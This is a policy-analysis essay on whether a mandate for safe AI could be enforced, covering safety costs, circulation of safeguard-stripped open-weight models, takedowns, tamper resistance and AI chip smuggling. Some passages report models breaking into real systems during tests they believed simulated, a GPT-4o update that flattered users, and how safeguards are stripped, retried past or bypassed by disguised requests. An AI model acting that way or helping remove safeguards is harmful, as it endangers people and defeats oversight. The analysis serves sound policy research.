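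The method works for medicines because trials measure what happens to patients, and for aircraft because investigators have spent decades learning which faults cause crashes. AI regulators have much less evidence to work from. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of evaluation as still in its early stages. Baker and colleagues add that checking that a system complies with a technical rule does not show that the rule addresses the danger. Models also change too fast to build up a long safety record. Anthropic described Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and outsiders were writing about Mythos 5.2 by mid-November.

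Even a developer looking for problems can miss them in its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests the models had been told were simulations. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts the search had missed, and was discovered in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

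These incidents also led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. A regulator would need the power to reopen a certificate when such evidence appeared, and a way to learn of problems that a less open developer did not disclose. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but how well the programmes work depends on how many employees know of a violation and how loyal they are.

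Open-weight models fit this system badly. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that these models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, across several jurisdictions. A certificate for the original file does not cover the altered versions. A hospital that retrained a certified model on its own medical notes would need a new assessment, even if the change was harmless.

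The regulator could instead presume that any unlisted model is illegal. An inspector at a bank or hospital would then only have to show that a model had no valid attestation, not that it was dangerous. The EU's ban on using CFCs helped inspectors in a similar way, because they did not have to prove that a gas was new. But the presumption would also ban many harmless adaptations until someone paid to have them assessed.

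## How much cheaper is unsafe AI than safe AI?

Certification is only one of the costs that a mandate would add to safe AI. Researchers call the extra cost of making a system safe the alignment tax, or safety tax. Some use the term only for ability that a model loses in safety training, a sense that *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. But a buyer deciding whether to break the law would count every cost:

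alignment tax = safety training + computing for safeguards + useful requests wrongly refused + lost ability + paperwork.

Measuring this tax requires comparing the same model with and without its safeguards. Open-weight models are often much cheaper than closed models, which stay on their developers' computers. But they also come from other developers, differ in quality, and run on the computers of many competing companies, so the price gap doesn't measure the tax.

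### Training and running the safeguards

Safety training itself can be very cheap. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, to refuse harmful requests. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 examples took 10 to 15 minutes on eight Nvidia H200 chips. Even at $10 an hour per chip, that would cost at most $20.

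Testing a safeguard costs far more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that people spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get past one of Anthropic's safeguards, which would cost about $174,000 at $100 an hour. But a developer pays for this testing only once per safeguard, and a large developer can spread the cost over millions of customers.

Other safeguards add a cost to every request. One is a classifier, a separate model that reads the conversation and blocks the reply if it looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early prototype that resisted attacks but refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing. The paper reports that an improved version added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model and refused an extra 0.38 per cent of 5,000 conversations drawn at random from Anthropic's chat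 service, or about 19 of them.

A year later, Anthropic put the extra computing at about 1 per cent. Most of the saving came from running the expensive classifier on fewer conversations. If a first check costs c₁ per conversation and sends a share s of them to a second check that costs c₂, the average cost is

c₁ + s × c₂.

In an intermediate version, the first classifier cost a third as much to run as the second and passed about 10 per cent of traffic on to it. The average cost was therefore 1/3 + 0.10, or 0.43 of the cost of running the second classifier on all traffic. The later version replaced the first classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the main model has already produced while writing its reply. The probe cost almost nothing to run and passed on 5.5 per cent of traffic, so the average cost fell to about 0.055, an eighth of the intermediate figure.

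| Version | Computing, relative to earlier design | Serious weaknesses per million attacks | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading request and reply together | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

Safety therefore became cheaper without becoming weaker, although the last version's score for weaknesses rests on a single successful attack.

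In December 2025 the last version ran alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic and flagged 0.05 per cent of requests for refusal. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with 0.38 per cent a year earlier. But in their comparison the earlier design refused only 0.073 per cent, so the redesign may explain little of the improvement. Some of the flagged requests were presumably dangerous, so the rate of wrongful refusals would be even lower.

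These classifiers screen only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few customers ask about. A standard that also covered fraud would probably block many more ordinary requests, because an email about an unpaid invoice can read the same whether or not the invoice is real. Refusals would also affect some customers more than others. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, so a chemistry department might see far more refusals than one in 2,000.

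### Lost ability and paperwork

Safety training may make a model worse at other work. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a way to avoid this, defines the loss as

tax = reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after it,

or zero if the score did not fall. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) builds the loss into its definition instead, as something that safety training "will inevitably" cause. Experiments have not settled whether it is inevitable, but they show that it depends heavily on the training data.

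Huang and colleagues tested the model s1.1-32B on three sets of hard mathematics and science questions. Before safety training, it got 63 per cent right on average and gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of 1,000 harmful prompts. They then trained it on examples with a short, fixed line of thought followed by a flat refusal. Harmful answers fell below 1 per cent, but accuracy fell to 32 per cent, lower than the 41 per cent the underlying model had scored before it was trained to reason. Training on examples that contained long reasoning before the refusal reduced accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to 31 per cent of the prompts.

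The longer examples had very different effects on other models. A DeepSeek model lost only one point on the science questions, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had written the examples. Another model, LIMO-32B, lost eight points and became no safer.

These methods were crude, since an academic team gave finished models a few minutes of extra training. Other researchers have tried freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning, or rewarding the model for safety and ability together. The 2025 survey found that such methods reduced the loss but did not quite remove it. Outsiders cannot measure the loss in the leading closed models, because developers do not release the versions without safety training. The loss cannot be crippling, though, since closed models with safeguards still lead the general rankings.

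Paperwork is the hardest part to price because so few AI mandates exist. Much of its cost would be fixed. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. If certification cost $1 million, it would add $1 per million tokens for a developer that sold a trillion tokens, but only one cent per million for one that sold 100 trillion. Small developers would therefore have the strongest reason to skip it. Some buyers already have a paperwork reason to choose closed models, which usually come with arrangements for security audits and health privacy, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

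### Closed models against open-weight models

The price gap between closed and open-weight models is much larger than any of these safeguard costs. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. In the summer of 2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, weighted by use, and open-weight models cost $0.23. The open models scored about 90 per cent as well on a test of advanced science, yet they accounted for only about 20 per cent of the tokens and 4 per cent of the revenue.

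Safeguards explain very little of that price difference. Adding the 23.7 per cent overhead of the 2025 classifiers to an open model would have raised its price from $0.23 to $0.28. Competition explains more, because only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5 on OpenRouter, whereas 16 companies offered the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 and had to undercut one another.

Nagle and Yue found that open models got 63 to 88 per cent less use than closed models with similar prices and test scores. They suggest that many customers paid more for closed models because of switching costs, trust in familiar brands and reluctance to use foreign models, but they could not separate these causes.

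Test scores may also overstate how good open models are. *How far behind are open models?* estimates from 17 benchmarks that open models are 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. Some customers may have noticed the difference in daily use and had good reason to pay for better models. Running an open model also takes work. In a survey for Mozilla of about 1,400 developers, 27 per cent named computing costs as a difficulty and 24 per cent named maintenance, while only 17 per cent said performance was not good enough.

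Reluctance to use open-weight models seems to be fading. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, an investor's blog post, puts open models' share of tokens there at 69 per cent. But OpenRouter handled only about 1 per cent of the market in 2025, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* warns that OpenRouter's figures overrepresent models that customers cannot get through other services. The open share of the wider market could be much lower.

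At the top of the market, open models have lost some of their price advantage. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, lists the Chinese model at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same, and Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much. Prices per token can mislead because models need different numbers of tokens for the same job. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares what pairs of models cost to run on hacking tasks that both could reliably solve. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

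*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures the quality lost by choosing an open model as a delay, counted from the day a closed model first reached the open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

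Other measures give longer lags. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. For hacking ability, AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months in the models it tested. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open model 6 to 7 months behind in hacking.

### Two buyers

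A firm that uses AI to sort 500,000 customer emails a month, at 2,000 tokens each, would use a billion tokens a month. A delay of a few months hardly matters for such work, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain ground in repetitive tasks like this. With Nagle and Yue's prices and Anthropic's published rates, and if an employee has to handle every email the model refuses at a cost of $1 each, the firm's monthly costs would be as follows.

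| Model | Computing | Refused emails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, no safeguards | $230 | $0 | $230 |
| Same model, early 2025 classifiers | $285 | $1,900 | $2,185 |
| Same model, 2026 classifiers | $232 | $250 | $482 |
| Closed, 2026 classifiers included in price | $1,860 | $250 | $2,110 |

The price gap is about $250 a month if the firm can buy a certified version of the same model, but almost $1,900 if only closed models have certificates. A regulator could therefore remove most of the temptation by making sure some cheap models are certified.

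Nearly all of the $250 comes from refusals, and the true figure is probably lower, because customer emails rarely resemble questions about weapons. The estimated computing cost may be too low, because the classifier would be larger relative to a cheap model than it is relative to Claude. Even if the second classifier cost as much per token as the model, checking 5.5 per cent of the emails would add only about $13.

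Lost ability could cost the firm far more. If safety training made the model mishandle one more email in every hundred, the firm would spend $5,000 a month correcting 5,000 mistakes at $1 each. Scores on difficult mathematics do not show whether this would happen, and there may be no loss on such simple work. To find out, the firm would have to test both versions on its own emails.

If unsafe AI saves a firm $250 a month, or $3,000 a year, a subsidy of that size for safe AI would cancel the saving. A $300,000 fine would do the same if inspectors had a 1% chance of catching the firm each year.

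A fraudster would have no financial reason to switch to a safe model that refused to help him, even if it were free. Suppose he uses ten million tokens a month to write to victims and makes $5,000 from them. At $0.23 per million tokens, an open-weight model costs him $2.30. Switching to the free safe model would save him that $2.30 but lose him the $5,000.

More generally, let V be his income from using the unsafe model, c its cost, p the chance of capture and F the penalty. He would give it up only for a subsidy greater than

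V − c − p × F.

Without a penalty, the government would have to pay a fraudster almost his entire criminal income to stop using an unsafe model. Even then, he could take the money and secretly keep using it. A heavier penalty might change his choice, but he already faces prosecution for the fraud itself.

In practice a safe model would not refuse everything a fraudster asked for, because many fraudulent messages look innocent. He could also try to trick it into helping with the rest, but this can make the model much less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two methods of disguising requests on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on advanced science questions fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one method and 32 per cent with the other.

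He may not need to trick a safe model. AISI found that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, so the testers simply asked again. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

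Nobody knows how many buyers resemble the fraudster. Bengio and colleagues say that systematic data on how common AI-assisted fraud is remain limited.

### Falling prices and free copies

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score was falling about 13-fold a year. Mozilla's figures show a slower decline of roughly threefold a year, with the cheapest model at the level of GPT-4 becoming about 60 times cheaper in 45 months. The two rates need not agree, because Mozilla tracks list prices at one fixed and now modest level of ability. Prices can also rise. In August 2026, DeepSeek more than doubled its price for output.

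If the firm's use of AI did not grow, the $1,630 difference between its computing costs for closed and open models would shrink at the faster rate to about $125 after one year and less than $10 after two. The $250 it spends on refusals would not shrink, because it pays for staff time. As computing gets cheaper, developers could therefore do more to encourage compliance by reducing wrongful refusals than by making safeguards run faster.

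As AI gets cheaper, fraudsters gain access to more capable unsafe models but no reason to prefer safe ones. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the leading models' performance within a year. A fraudster could run such a model at home, where no hosting company would see his requests.

The ban on CFCs raised their price, which made smuggling profitable but also gave drivers a reason to convert their cars to use a substitute. A ban would not make a published AI model scarce in the same way, because copying it costs almost nothing.

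Few people will pay much for a file that others give away, so selling copies would attract fewer professional smugglers. But the banned model would also never become too expensive to use. Sellers could still charge for the computing power to run it, or for a closed model's stolen weights if nobody had published them yet.

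## What unsafe AI already circulates, and can it be withdrawn?

Anyone can already download thousands of AI models whose safeguards have been removed, for free. Most are on Hugging Face, a website where companies and hobbyists publish AI models. Removing a model's safeguards is cheap and no longer takes much skill. People who do it often say so in the model's name or description, so researchers can find these models by searching for a few telltale words.

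Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched for 18 such terms and, after excluding image generators and other unrelated software, listed 8,608 repositories as of September 2025. A repository is a page of model files, usually for a single model. These made up less than half a per cent of the models on the site. Some may never have lost any safeguards, since "roleplay" was one of the search terms, and the search must have missed models whose names give no sign that safeguards were removed.

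Sokhansanj then tested 20 of these models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe prompts, including requests for help with fraud, election disinformation and evading regulations. On average, the unmodified models complied with 19.2 per cent of the prompts and the modified models with 80.0 per cent. For requests for harmful instructions, such as a script for a scam, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75 per cent.

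The comparison group had only five models, and one of them complied with 39 per cent of the prompts, so the other four must have averaged about 14 per cent. The selection of stripped models also favoured large and recent ones. These flaws are unlikely to explain a gap of 60 percentage points. A more important limit is that the test measured only whether models complied, and a small model may comply but give bad instructions. Stripped models with 14 billion parameters sometimes complied as often as models five times their size, which usually contain more knowledge.

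Stripping a model of its refusals can also change it in ways its users did not want. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared original and stripped versions of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen on a forecasting task. The stripped Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the stripped Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both also used fewer words of doubt when they criticised their own answers. A firm that chose a stripped model only to avoid refusals might therefore get worse advice, which makes the lower price less of an advantage for honest buyers.

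### Counting the supply

In spring 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models whose safeguards had been removed by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The method was still new in 2024 and has since overtaken older ones, so the tenfold rise overstates the overall growth in models without safeguards.

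10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers all methods of stripping models and separates newly stripped models from copies. People published about 89 newly stripped models a month from January 2024 to October 2025, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. More than 40 per cent of the newly stripped models therefore appeared in those last four and a half months.

Other researchers used a broader definition. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) started from 1,218 models known to lack safeguards and followed the declared links from each model to its relatives and its training data. The researchers checked 84 of the models they found this way, and all lacked safeguards. But their total includes models that never had safeguards, such as an early Mistral model with 19 million downloads. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*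 (Stokel-Walker, November 2026) gave a count based on the labels that uploaders attach.

| Who reported it | Period | What the number covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | To September 2025 | Repositories found by keyword, including copies | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Newly stripped models | 3,471 |
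| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Repackaged copies of stripped models | 8,164 |
| Michigan Public | Spring 2026 | Models stripped by one method | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with labels saying that safeguards are gone | Over 6,500 |

The later totals are lower than some of the earlier ones because labels and single methods catch fewer models, so they don't suggest that the supply has shrunk. The most useful figures are from 10a Labs, which found about 3,500 different stripped models. Other people had repackaged each of them 2.4 times on average, usually compressing it to run on a home computer. However, an AI model did the sorting, and nobody measured how often it was wrong.

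### Criminal services and other customers

Criminals have built businesses on these models. Lin and colleagues searched seven directories of AI tools and found 52 web services that ran on models without safeguards. The services offered erotic role-play, help with hacking and malicious code. One role-play service reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. If every user had paid, the service would have taken in about $280,000 a month.

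The team also found 32 listings related to such models on three underground forums. Experienced members were teaching newcomers to build substitutes for the criminal chatbots on sale there. Shutting down one of those chatbots would therefore inconvenience its customers but do less to stop them, since they could learn to build substitutes.

10a Labs searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended stripped models. It classed 411 of them (25 per cent) as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve lawful or harmful purposes. Most of the applications probably have few users, since together they had about 11,600 "stars", GitHub's form of bookmark, an average of about seven each.

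Nobody can see what people do with a model on their own computer, so evidence of actual harm is mostly anecdotal. Michigan Public reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack. It also reports lawful uses, such as security research and law enforcement simulations of terrorist attacks.

Hugging Face itself needed a less restricted model in 2026, after an AI agent broke into its systems. Closed models refused to help its staff analyse the attacker's code, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), so they ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers. GLM-5.2 still had its safeguards, but it refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in SaferAI's test. A mandate strict enough to exclude it would have denied the staff that tool unless they had an exemption.

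Companies openly sell models altered to refuse fewer requests. One start-up launched such a version of GLM-5.3 in late summer 2026, a month after the original came out, for developers frustrated by the caution of closed models. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) reports that this version still won't write text about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Another company, Venice.ai, charges $0.20 per million tokens read for its uncensored model. That is close to the average of $0.23 that customers paid for open-weight models in the summer of 2025, so buyers don't pay a black-market premium like the one on CFC-12.

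### Why downloads are not users

Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, not much more than the 38.4 million for one ordinary model, a small version of Qwen.

Neither figure measures how many people use these models. Fortune (2026) reports Alibaba's statement that its Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months. That clearly exceeds the number of people who downloaded them, because much of the traffic is automatic. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the example of a popular program whose routine tests keep fetching an old model that hardly anyone uses. Rented computers also add to the total, because a new machine starts empty and has to download the model again.

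Download counts can also understate use. A criminal service that downloads a model once and runs it for 14,000 customers adds one download, while a developer who fetches the model onto a new machine every working day adds about 250 a year. Hugging Face had no download figures for almost a tenth of Sokhansanj's repositories, and it does not count copies that people pass on by other routes.

Even a perfect count of users would be a poor measure of harm, because one person planning an attack matters more than thousands who want ruder fiction. Download figures are most useful for showing where people get their models, because a regulator enforcing a mandate could intervene there.

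### A mostly legal stock

Most of the stripped models in circulation are legal. 商傳媒 reports that no US federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models. The safety checks that the US government introduced in August 2026 are voluntary and do not cover open-source models.

Private rules are stricter but not always enforced. Lin and colleagues say that uploading such models breaches Hugging Face's content policy, but that the company acts only when a user complains. They also found that at least a quarter of the open models behind the web services were used in breach of their licences. A developer could sue over this if it could find the operator and thought the case worth the money.

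If a mandate to use safe AI passed today, people would already have a large stock of lawfully acquired unsafe models, as they had CFCs when that ban began. Each refill used up some of the stockpiled CFCs, but using an AI model doesn't deplete it.

Child sexual abuse is the main area where lawmakers have targeted AI tools themselves. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common way to make synthetic abuse images. In February 2025, the British government introduced a bill to make it a crime to create, possess or distribute AI tools designed for this purpose, punishable by up to five years in prison.

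It would be harder to extend such an offence to stripped models in general. A court need not ask why a defendant had a tool made to produce abuse images, because it has no ordinary lawful use, but a stripped language model might belong to a criminal, a security researcher or a novelist. Possession is also hard to detect. The most common size in Sokhansanj's list is about 16 gigabytes, small enough for a memory stick, and police would usually find such a file only after seizing a computer for some other reason. In the earlier deterrence formula, a possession offence raises F, the penalty, much more than p, the chance of capture.

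### Hosts as a choke point

Websites are easier to supervise than sharing by memory stick, and a few sites handle most of the traffic. According to The AI Wire, Hugging Face analysed its own site in August 2026 and found that 1.5 per cent of repositories accounted for 99.2 per cent of downloads. That would be about 44,000 repositories out of 2.96 million.

Other counts also show that downloads are concentrated in a small share of models. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that the 200 most popular models, 0.01 per cent of the total, accounted for 49.6 per cent of downloads. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024) had earlier found that 1 per cent of models accounted for 99 per cent. The exact percentages are less reliable. In March about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads, but in August the share was 85.6 per cent. This would mean that the number of models with at least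 200 downloads fell from about a million to 430,000 in five months. A model's lifetime downloads cannot fall, so the two reports must have counted differently, unless people deleted models on a huge scale.

These figures describe the whole site, where small models for searching and sorting text dominate. For stripped models, which are more relevant, Sokhansanj found that five accounts supplied 60.6 per cent of the recorded downloads and 20 accounts supplied 85.8 per cent. 10a Labs likewise found that three accounts had made 52 per cent of the repackaged copies. Hugging Face could therefore close a handful of accounts and remove the versions that most people download.

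Convenience seems to matter a great deal to the people who build on these models. New GitHub applications that used them rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began before the surge in newly stripped models and coincided with improvements to Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with a single command. Ollama's catalogue included one family of stripped models by default, and 30 per cent of the applications used that family. If developers mostly take whatever is easiest to install, removing stripped models from the main catalogues would deter many of them. The timing is only suggestive, though, because the models also became more capable over those months.

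Some intermediaries already mostly avoid uncensored models. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter. Regulators can also fine a company like Hugging Face, which the chip maker Nvidia has bought.

According to Hugging Face, interest in a typical open model lasts only about six weeks. A regulator that took six months to order a model's removal would usually act after most people who wanted it already had it.

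### What survives a removal

Developers can withdraw a closed model after releasing it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and the company then restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that it could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

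Copies under other accounts make removal harder still. Suppose that n accounts hold a copy of the same stripped model, and that the host finds and removes each copy with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that at least one copy survives is

1 − qⁿ.

A stripped model has about three copies on average, counting the original. If the host finds 90 per cent of copies, the chance that at least one of the three survives is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent. Popular models have more copies. Other people had made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, or roughly ten per model counting the original. With ten copies, the chance that at least one survives is 65 per cent.

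A host could improve these odds by tracing a model's relatives, so that finding one copy leads it to the rest. Lin and colleagues showed that this works at present, but their method relies on what uploaders choose to declare about a model's origins. Uploaders would presumably stop declaring those origins if doing so led to removal.

Other sites would also have to cooperate. Lin and colleagues found that 33 per cent of the models they identified on Hugging Face were also on at least one of five other platforms. If Hugging Face had deleted all of them, people could still have found that third elsewhere, and the rest would have been harder to get only until someone uploaded them again.

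If platforms took down models stripped of their safeguards, someone would probably keep them in circulation. The developer of a popular tool for stripping models told NPR that he was working to keep it available in case that happened. He objects to a few companies deciding what AI may say, and thinks unrestricted models should not be reserved for the powerful.

The removals so far have been too small to test properly whether unsafe AI can be withdrawn. In November 2026 Stokel-Walker reported that Hugging Face had taken down one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many others up. An account that had made 936 of the copies in 10a Labs' data also disappeared from the site. 10a Labs says copies of those models persist elsewhere, but it collected its data before the account disappeared, so it could not measure whether fewer people used them afterwards.

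Image models provide a clearer example. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing them, banned models made to imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. By July the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, where other users had reuploaded them.

### When ChatGPT was out of reach

There is better evidence of how users respond when a hosted service is blocked. In spring 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data protection authority. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the GitHub activity of programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made more use of tools for bypassing internet blocks.

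Scientists also used ChatGPT in countries where OpenAI did not offer it, such as China and Russia. Honglin Bao, Mengyi Sun and Misha Teplitskiy looked for signs of ChatGPT's writing style in scientific papers posted online before peer review. By August 2023 these signs were slightly more common in papers from the restricted countries than in papers from elsewhere. The restriction may still have reduced use. Many scientists in those countries write in English as a second language and had more reason to want help, so without the restriction the difference might have been larger.

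In both cases the service kept running elsewhere, so users only had to disguise their location. They also wanted ordinary help with code and prose, and the service had few good substitutes in early 2023. Under a mandate, programmers who lost access to an unsafe model could switch to a safe one, so most would have little reason to evade the rule. People who want what only the unsafe model will do would have the same motive to evade it as the Italian programmers had, and would probably keep trying for longer.

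### Safeguards that survive modification

Regulators would have far fewer unsafe models to track down if safeguards survived when someone altered a model. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to achieve this. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 open-weight models withstood nine kinds of tampering, including five versions that other teams had trained to resist it.

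The team tried 40 variations of each kind of tampering on each model. They kept only results in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test, since a badly damaged model is of little use to a criminal. They then scored the remaining models' answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for a specific and convincing answer. Every model, including the five with special defences, scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering.

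All 21 models were small, with up to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently. But people most often strip safeguards from small models. In 10a Labs' data, 41 per cent of the stripped models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

The inventors of these defences have tended to overrate them. Many report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile retraining. But according to a review by Casper and colleagues, when other teams attacked similar defences, the best withstood only several hundred steps.

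Casper and colleagues argue that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so a defence can only make removal more expensive. This deters people less than it would with a physical product, because a safeguard only has to be removed once. A smuggler has to spend money and risk getting caught with every cylinder of CFC-12. If a safeguard cost $100,000 to remove, hardly any individual would pay, but one group could pay and publish the result, which would work out to $10 each for 10,000 users. The defence therefore has to be too expensive for the richest group willing to share its work, not just for the average user.

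Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering the text it learns from. Someone who removes the safeguards from such a model gets one that no longer refuses dangerous requests but lacks the knowledge to fulfil them. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats. One filter needed less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. Another team's filter made no useful difference to gpt-oss, so the effect of filtering seems to depend on the details.

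Filtering works best when the danger lies in a whole field of specialist knowledge. It has not given lasting protection against simpler tendencies, such as abusive language or a willingness to answer harmful requests. Hacking is even harder to filter out, because defenders need most of the knowledge that attackers use. Filtering may not prevent fraud at all, since fraud often takes only ordinary writing skill.

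Any defence would protect only models released after developers adopted it. The stripped models of 2026 will keep working, though they will fall further behind the best systems each year. That would hinder someone who needs the latest abilities to find new flaws in well-defended software, but a fraudster who only needs persuasive emails may never want anything better than what he can download now.

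## Can customs controls on AI chips support a mandate?

Unlike an AI model, which can be copied for almost nothing, a chip cannot be copied. Training a large model, or serving one to millions of people, takes thousands of specialised chips, most of them designed by Nvidia, an American company. These chips are shipped across borders with customs papers, as cylinders of refrigerant are. A government that could not withdraw an unsafe model might still limit the hardware available to run it.

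The American attempt to keep advanced chips out of China is the closest thing to a trial of this idea. The US Commerce Department restricted exports of these chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The controls are meant to limit a rival's access to computing power rather than to ensure that AI is used safely. Smuggling chips to a Chinese laboratory is illegal even if the laboratory uses them to build a safe model, but an American who runs a model stripped of its safeguards on lawfully bought chips breaks no American law. The controls are therefore evidence only about customs enforcement.

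Export controls on AI chips bound for China are also a hard test of customs enforcement. Countries that had banned CFCs wanted to keep smuggled gas out, but China wants the chips and selling them there is legal, so smugglers only have to deceive the exporting side. A mandate that China had also adopted should be easier to enforce.

### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. It is also about as much as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time.

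China had acquired roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents by buying chips legally or making its own. Smuggled chips would therefore make up about a fifth of its total at the low end of the estimate and 57 per cent at the high end.

Epoch AI reached these figures by two methods. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing outside China:

chips smuggled = chips alleged × share that reached China / share of smuggling detected.

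Known allegations of chip smuggling to China total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The true number could be higher, because smugglers presumably also moved chips that nobody noticed, or lower, because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China.

Two cases make up almost 90% of the total. In one, prosecutors accuse people at Supermicro, an American server maker, of selling $2.5 billion of servers to a company that was passing them on to China. The indictment says most of the servers went to China, but it specifies only $510 million worth that arrived. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia counted about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining chips, about 50,000, may be in China, but Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of them are.

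The total depends most on the share of smuggling that is detected, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI's median estimate is 25 per cent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. At that rate the first method gives 530,000 H100-equivalents, which implies that only about 130,000 of the alleged chips reached China. The same 130,000 would imply a total of about 160,000 if the detection rate were 80 per cent, and 1.3 million if it were 10 per cent.

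The second method estimates sales inside China by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024, but estimates of annual sales per dealer range from about 200 chips to 12,000, so this method is no more precise than the first. If 75 dealers had each sold 1,600 chips in a year, the total would have been 120,000. Epoch AI then adds chips that buyers obtained without a dealer, and gets a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years.

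The two results are close, but both depend partly on the same newspaper investigations. Averaging them also gives a narrower range than either method alone. The low ends were 180,000 and 230,000 before averaging, so 290,000 is a less reliable minimum than it appears.

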